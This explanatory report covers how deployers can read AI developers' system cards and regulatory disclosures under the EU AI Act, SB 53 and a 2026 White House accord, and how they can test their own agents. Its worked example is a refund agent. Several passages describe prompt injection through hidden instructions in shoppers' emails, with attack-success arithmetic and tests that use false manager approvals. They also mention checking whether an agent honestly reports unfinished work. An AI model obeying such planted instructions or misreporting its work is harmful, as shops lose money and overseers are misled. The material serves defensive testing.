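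METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer's promises under the Code might look like. It is written for an imaginary company and combines the Code with SB 53. The company would complete a model report before each market release, update it when the risks changed materially, and publish summaries. When choosing which risks to study, it would consider a model's abilities and also its tendencies, including deception, hallucination and poor reliability. If real developers do the same, the AI Office may hold some of the evidence that deployers most want.

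Google's public report on Gemini 4 Argon is called a *Safety & Security Report*. Its name is similar to that of the report the AI Office received, but it may not contain everything in that report.

The reasons for keeping dangerous details confidential don't apply to hallucination rates or misreported refunds, but the Code does not require developers to separate such results and pass them on to deployers.

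### High-risk systems

The EU has also given some product builders a stronger right, but it is not yet in force. It covers makers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 25 of the AI Act, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), will require these makers and their model suppliers to have a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the makers need to comply fully with the Act.

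A related rule applies when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the company targeted access for testing where this is relevant to compliance. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may make its system high-risk. A company planning to turn a general assistant into a recruitment tool would need to check for such a clause first.

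The same regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 25, because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that handles refunds would probably not be high-risk, so the customer-service firm could not rely on the Article 25 duties even then.

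### The American accord

The United States still has no general federal duty like those in California and New York, but the White House has obtained new promises from companies. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, so the accord's title does not limit it to some future system.

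On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying it out. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check the companies against.

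Outside auditors could make launch documents more reliable, but the December deadline applies only to hiring them, not to publishing their findings. The Gemini 2.5 Pro case is a reason to be cautious about any promise of a public report that doesn't specify when it will appear or what it will contain.

### A deployer's right to the evidence

No duty now in force gives deployers a right to the full evidence behind a launch document. California requires public summaries, which developers may redact, and New York will do the same from January. Under the EU's Code, the full Model Report goes to the AI Office. Article 53 guarantees downstream companies an explanation of the model, but not clearly the test results. Article 25 will come closest to such a right, but it will cover only high-risk systems and only the information their makers need to comply.

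| Rule | Document | Recipient | Deadline | Use to a deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledges, 2023–24 | Report on a major new model | Public | No clear date | Limitations and test results, if the developer keeps its promise |
| California's SB 53 | Transparency report | Public | By the model's release | Intended uses, restrictions and languages; a summary of catastrophic risks from large developers |
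| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for incidents; normally every three months for summaries | Almost none, since they are confidential |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Transparency report | Public | By the model's release | Same as in California |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Incident reports | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Almost none, since they are confidential |
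| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | Information for downstream companies | Companies building the model into a system | Within 14 days of a request, under the Code | Help with integration and an account of limitations; test results not listed |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Technical documentation, with test results | AI Office and national authorities | On request | No right to see it |
| EU Code of Practice | Safety and Security Model Report | AI Office | Before the model goes on the market | Only what the developer chooses to publish |
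| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Written agreement on information and access | Makers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Information and technical access needed to comply |
| White House accord, 2026 | No public document tied to the deadline | None specified | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | None until someone publishes the findings |

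## How should a product builder use these documents?

Deployers have little legal right to the evidence behind a launch document, so most have to combine what developers publish with their own tests. There is very little research on how they do this. No published study seems to have measured how many product builders read frontier models' system cards, or what they do differently afterwards. The closest evidence comes from interviews and surveys about model documentation and testing in general.

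### What builders read and what they ask for

For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 16 people who build software on pre-trained models and surveyed 86. Five of the 16 interviewees described checking published information about a model's robustness or ethical problems. Fourteen tested for failures themselves, and eight relied on other companies to follow good practice. Most of the interviewees came from Hugging Face, where many models have thin documentation, so customers of OpenAI or Anthropic may read more documentation than they did.

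Survey respondents strongly agreed that poor documentation was a problem, giving it an average score of 4.26 out of 5, tied for highest with a shortage of staff. But ten of the eleven problems listed averaged at least 4, and only four interviewees had brought up documentation. Poor documentation is a real problem, but the survey hardly shows that it is the main one.

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, studied people whose position is closer to that of the customer-service firm. They interviewed 19 practitioners, most of whom built products on models they reached through an API. Twelve started with "vibe checks", trying the system informally to get a feel for what it could do. Some consulted leaderboards to shorten the list of candidate models. None reported running a comprehensive set of benchmarks on a product in use, and one found such benchmarks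 "bordering on useless".

Public results seem more useful for rejecting a model than for choosing one. In 19 interviews for *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) found that a low benchmark score could stop a deployment, but a high one did not guarantee it. One participant in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), an earlier interview study, described having six or seven cards open at once, mainly to rule models out.

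Launch documents can be used the same way. If a developer forbids the firm's intended use, or reports a serious weakness in the relevant setting, the firm can save weeks of testing. But the firm can't learn from these documents how well its refund agent works, because the developer has never seen the agent.

For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, ten of whom discussed how a single headline score hides differences within a test. Participants in the 2022 study often wanted something they could show to colleagues, and a long system card is poorly suited to that. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposals for documenting AI and 22 papers with evidence on their use, and concluded that a document written for compliance may give a deployer little practical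 guidance.

### Reading the documents

A deployer should start by writing down the exact name of the model in its own software, including any version number or date, along with the access tier and the company that hosts it. It needs these details to tell which document applies. Some readers in the 2022 study were confused because they had to combine a base model's card with the card for its fine-tuned version. Readers also have to combine two documents when a developer covers a new model in an addendum to an older card. The deployer should record any difference between the tested model and the one it will receive, such as an earlier snapshot or missing filters.

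The next parts to read are the summary, which quickly shows what the developer thinks has changed, and the change log, which may contain corrections like the one OpenAI made to GPT-6 Astra's health scores. Saving a dated copy of the whole card is worthwhile because a firm that later has to explain its choice of model will need the version it relied on.

The deployer can then note each threshold verdict and the safeguards the developer attached to it. For most products this takes a few minutes, and the deployer can leave the biology chapter to specialists.

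Finding the results most relevant to the product takes longer. The customer-service firm could search for "prompt injection", "refusal", "honesty" and "tool", then pick the tests whose setting, number of attempts and safeguards are closest to its own agent's.

Comparing two developers' scores is risky even when the tests have the same name. Reuel and colleagues collected about 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. When several parties test the same model, their scores can differ widely. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, probably because their setups differed. Readers can seldom check the setup. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the developers gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the limit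 on answer length, and the outsiders gave about 17% of them. These figures mostly concern capability benchmarks, but a firm should be just as careful with safety scores, and it will learn more by running both models on the same 100 emails.

The last step in reading the documents is to list what no reported test covers. For the customer-service firm, this might include refunds, Finnish, attachments and conversations that continue over several days. The firm can send the list to the developer, which may have unpublished results. It may have little success, because large developers have far more expertise and bargaining power than most of their customers, as *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) points out. But the firm knows its shoppers and its refund rules much better than the developer does. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar division of knowledge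 under the EU's AI Act, in which companies that build agents depend on the developer for information about the model but are better placed to understand its use. The firm can then plan its own tests to cover whatever remains on the list.

### What a threshold verdict changes

A deployer that sees a verdict such as "High", "Critical" or "cannot rule out" should expect filters and find out what they block, what its software receives when a request is blocked, and whether another model answers instead. Launch documents can also give early notice of filters on later models. OpenAI wrote on the page for its November 2025 *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* that this coding model had not reached High in cybersecurity, but that it expected models to do so "in the near future". By the following July, it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High. A network equipment maker that noticed the warning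 had more than six months to prepare its software for blocked requests.

On the same page, OpenAI distinguishes safeguards in the model, such as training against harmful tasks and prompt injection, from safeguards in the product, such as the agent's sandbox and internet access settings. A firm that puts such a model into its own software should assume that it has to supply the sandbox and network limits itself.

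Some deployers will also face account checks, though a shoe shop's supplier will rarely need to prepare for them. If the equipment maker's ordinary work looks like hacking, it should apply for trusted access before promising customers a launch date. It should also ask whether approval covers its customers or only its own staff.

Use restrictions matter to more firms. The customer-service firm has to pass the developer's rules on to the shops, because a shop that used the agent for something forbidden could put the firm's whole account at risk. Separate credentials for each shop would let the firm cut off one without stopping the others.

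The verdict also affects how carefully a firm should guard its access to the model. A stolen API key for a model with Critical cyber abilities is probably worth more to a criminal than a key for a weaker model, and any misuse would appear under the firm's name. Spending limits and alerts for unusual traffic are cheap precautions. A firm that hosts an open-weight model must also protect the computers that run it.

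Verdicts on dangerous capabilities do not show whether a billing assistant is accurate. OpenAI treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High in biology and found it below High in cybersecurity and self-improvement, but those verdicts do not show whether the model wrote correct code, which was its main purpose. More capable models may well make fewer billing errors on average, but a model that is highly capable in biology can still make basic ones, such as adding tax to an invoice twice. A verdict of "not reached" is no better as evidence of accuracy, since a model too weak to help with a cyberattack may also be too weak to read an invoice.

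### From disclosure to decision

The table shows how the customer-service firm could use what it reads to make decisions and choose tests. When a document leaves out information the firm needs, the firm still has to make the decision, so its own test matters more.

| Disclosure | Decision | Deployer's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, access tier and host | Which model to buy, and whether to fix the version | Run a standard set of cases through the same connection that customers will use |
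| Intended uses and restrictions | Whether the developer permits the product, and what to forbid in the shops' contracts | Compare the rules with a sample of what shops and shoppers actually ask for |
| Threshold verdict and its filters | Whether to accept the filters, apply for trusted access or choose another model | Send a typical day's harmless requests and count the blocks; check what the shopper sees |
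| Prompt injection results | Whether the agent may read outside text and move money in the same task | Hide instructions in emails, attachments and pasted text |
| Factual accuracy | Which answers must come from a record | Compare the agent's replies with the order records and the returns policy |
| Honesty about unfinished work | Whether to trust the agent's account of what it did | Switch off the payment system halfway through a refund |
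| Obedience to restrictions | Which limits to enforce in software | Claim that a manager has approved a refund above the limit |
| Results by language | Which markets to open first | Repeat the most important cases in each language |
| Change log or new release | Whether to switch, wait or retest | Run the old and new versions on the same cases |

### A refund agent that reads email

Suppose the firm's agent reads shoppers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The rates and sums in this example are illustrative and do not come from any developer's tests.

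An attacker sends emails with hidden instructions to approve a refund, and each attempt succeeds 0.5% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 200 fail is 0.995^200, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%.

A resistance rate of 99.5% looks reassuring in a table, but it gives a patient attacker better than even odds.

Real attempts may not be independent. Suppose one wording in 200 always works and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 200 times has only a 0.5% chance of success, but if that wording works, all 200 emails succeed. The average is still one success per 200 emails, as with independent attempts, but the losses come all at once. An attacker who reads the agent's replies and adjusts the next email could also have a much higher chance of success than 63%.

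The firm therefore needs to limit the damage from a successful attack as well as make one less likely. Its refund software could check that the order exists, that it has not already been refunded, and that the money goes back to the original payment method. It could also send any refund above £50 to a member of staff. With only these limits, 200 successful emails about 200 real orders could still cost £10,000, so the firm might add a daily ceiling of £1,000, after which a person has to approve every refund. These checks belong in the refund software because a rule in the system prompt is only more text in the model's input, and a hidden instruction might override it.

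Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless requests. If the agent receives 50,000 harmless requests a day, each from a different customer, the filter will block an average of 100 customers a day. If the errors are independent, the daily number will usually be between about 80 and 120. But if the filter reacts to a particular phrase, such as the name of a new kitchen knife, it might block nobody on most days and thousands on the day the knife goes on sale, even though the average is the same. Blocked customers need a way to reach a person, because trying again with the same words will probably trigger the same filter.

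Lowering one of these rates often raises the other. A stricter filter might cut successful injections from 0.5% to 0.1% but raise wrongful blocks from 0.2% to 1%. If the firm receives 200 attacks a day, the average number of successes would fall from 1 to 0.2. With a £50 limit, this would save at most £40 a day, while another 400 customers would have their requests blocked. The firm would probably keep the looser filter. It might decide differently if the agent could change the bank account that receives a shop's takings, because a single success could then cost far more.

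### The firm's own tests

A participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study said that "the right evaluation strategy has to be proportional to what is at stake". A few dozen test conversations might be enough for an agent that only reports delivery dates, but an agent that moves money needs many more. To rule out an injection success rate above 0.5% at 95% confidence, the firm would need to try about 600 different injection emails and have none succeed.

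Past tickets are a good source of ordinary cases because the firm already knows what should have happened. The test set should include refunds that staff rightly refused, since otherwise an agent that approves everything would get a perfect score.

It should also include people who use the product for purposes it wasn't designed for. Gao and colleagues compared their survey with 874 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. Survey respondents rated irresponsible or unintended use as the least important concern, but it played a part in about 31% of the incidents. In the firm's case, a shopper might ask the agent whether a food supplement is safe to take with medication.

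Another test checks that a shopper at one shop cannot see orders from another when the same agent serves both. No launch document can cover this, because it depends on how the firm connects the agent to the records.

Finding failures is often easier than fixing them. van der Maden and colleagues describe teams that had plenty of results but couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieval of documents or the model itself. A user's thumbs-down is especially unhelpful for finding the cause. One participant addressed this by tying each test to a requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product had broken.

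The customer-service firm could do this and also record the version of the model and prompt, the documents the agent retrieved and every action it took. If the agent gave a wrong deadline for returns, the firm could tell from the record whether the agent had received an old policy or misread the current one. The firm can correct an old policy in minutes, but a misreading may require a different prompt or model.

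The firm should repeat the tests whenever the model, prompt, tools or filters change, preferably with the old and new versions side by side. Chance could easily explain a small difference in the totals, such as 6 failures in 300 cases for the old version and 9 for the new one. The individual failures are more informative, because three new unauthorised refunds matter more than three clumsy apologies. Running a small set of harmless requests every day would also reveal unannounced changes to the filters.

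### System cards written by deployers

The shops that buy the agent are in much the same position as the firm was when it chose a model. They can read the developer's system card, but it doesn't cover the £50 limit, the connection to their order records or last month's faulty refunds. Several people at Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, have proposed that whoever builds an AI system should publish a card for the whole system.

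*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Hazard-Aware System Card with three essential parts. A system blueprint describes the components, the flow of data, the exact models and the intended use. A hazard analysis lists the harms that the builder found before release, with the probability of each and the safeguards against it. The third part records the security and safety problems that the builder has fixed in the current version. Companies can also choose to describe the hosting platform or the software that runs the model.

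The list of past problems is the most unusual part. Software companies already use shared identifiers, called CVEs, for security flaws, so everyone can tell which flaw a fix addresses. The proposal adds similar identifiers for safety hazards, with the prefix ASH (AI Safety Hazard).

Sidhpurwala and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary health chatbot. Users discover they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrities' wellness habits. The company labels the problem ASH-2025-0142, makes a separate safety model more sensitive to such questions, and tells the chatbot to refer users to a medical professional. It then publishes version 1.3 of the card, which names the hazard and the changed components. A hospital that used the chatbot could see what had gone wrong and test whether the fix worked.

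The example also shows how such a log could mislead. The entry for version 1.2 describes a parameter change meant to make the model faster, with no effect on safety components. But a change to the model can alter its answers even if every filter stays the same, so a customer who sees that entry should retest.

No central body issues the identifiers, so each company would number its own hazards, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues acknowledge could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion. AI hazards are also harder to fix than most software flaws, because a new instruction in a prompt may only make a bad answer less likely, while a patch can remove a faulty line of code. An entry marked "fixed" would be more informative if it included the failure rate before and after the change.

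Maintaining the card takes work, and Winecoff and Bogen found that documentation often suffers because people have little incentive to do it and it fits poorly into their daily routines. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose generating much of the card automatically each time the company builds the software, in a form that other programs can read. A customer could then set up a "release gate" that blocks an update if, for example, the card lists a hazard without a safeguard. Automatic generation would keep version numbers accurate with little effort, but it wouldn't find hazards that nobody had looked for. The gate could check that a safeguard is listed, but not that it works.

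Companies may also worry about helping competitors or attackers. The proposal lets them publish the design and the general hazards while sharing exact attack methods only with trusted contacts. The customer-service firm could tell shops that pasted emails once led to improper refunds without publishing the emails themselves.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues also compare the card with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for an organisation's procedures for managing AI. Each card covers one product, so a company could use its cards as evidence that it follows those procedures. A shop would learn little about a particular agent from a certificate alone.

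The format has been used at least once, by Red Hat, the company that proposed it. Red Hat announced a system card for Ask Red Hat, a chatbot for its subscribers, covering the system's components, data sources, purpose and limits. One card from the format's own proposer is not much evidence that other companies will adopt it or that customers will read it.

A shop that does receive such a card should look closely at the stated scope. The proposal defines a safety hazard as unexpected behaviour outside the system's intent and scope, and the scope can exclude known problems that the builder doesn't intend to fix. *Building Trust* (2024), which the proposal builds on, recommends stating precisely who should use a system, for what and how, partly so that people don't report problems the builder has already ruled out. That saves time when the exclusions are reasonable. But if the customer-service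 firm wrote that its agent "does not guarantee the accuracy of refund decisions", it could leave every mistaken refund out of its hazard log. The shops would then see an almost empty log even if the agent regularly lost them money through mistaken refunds.
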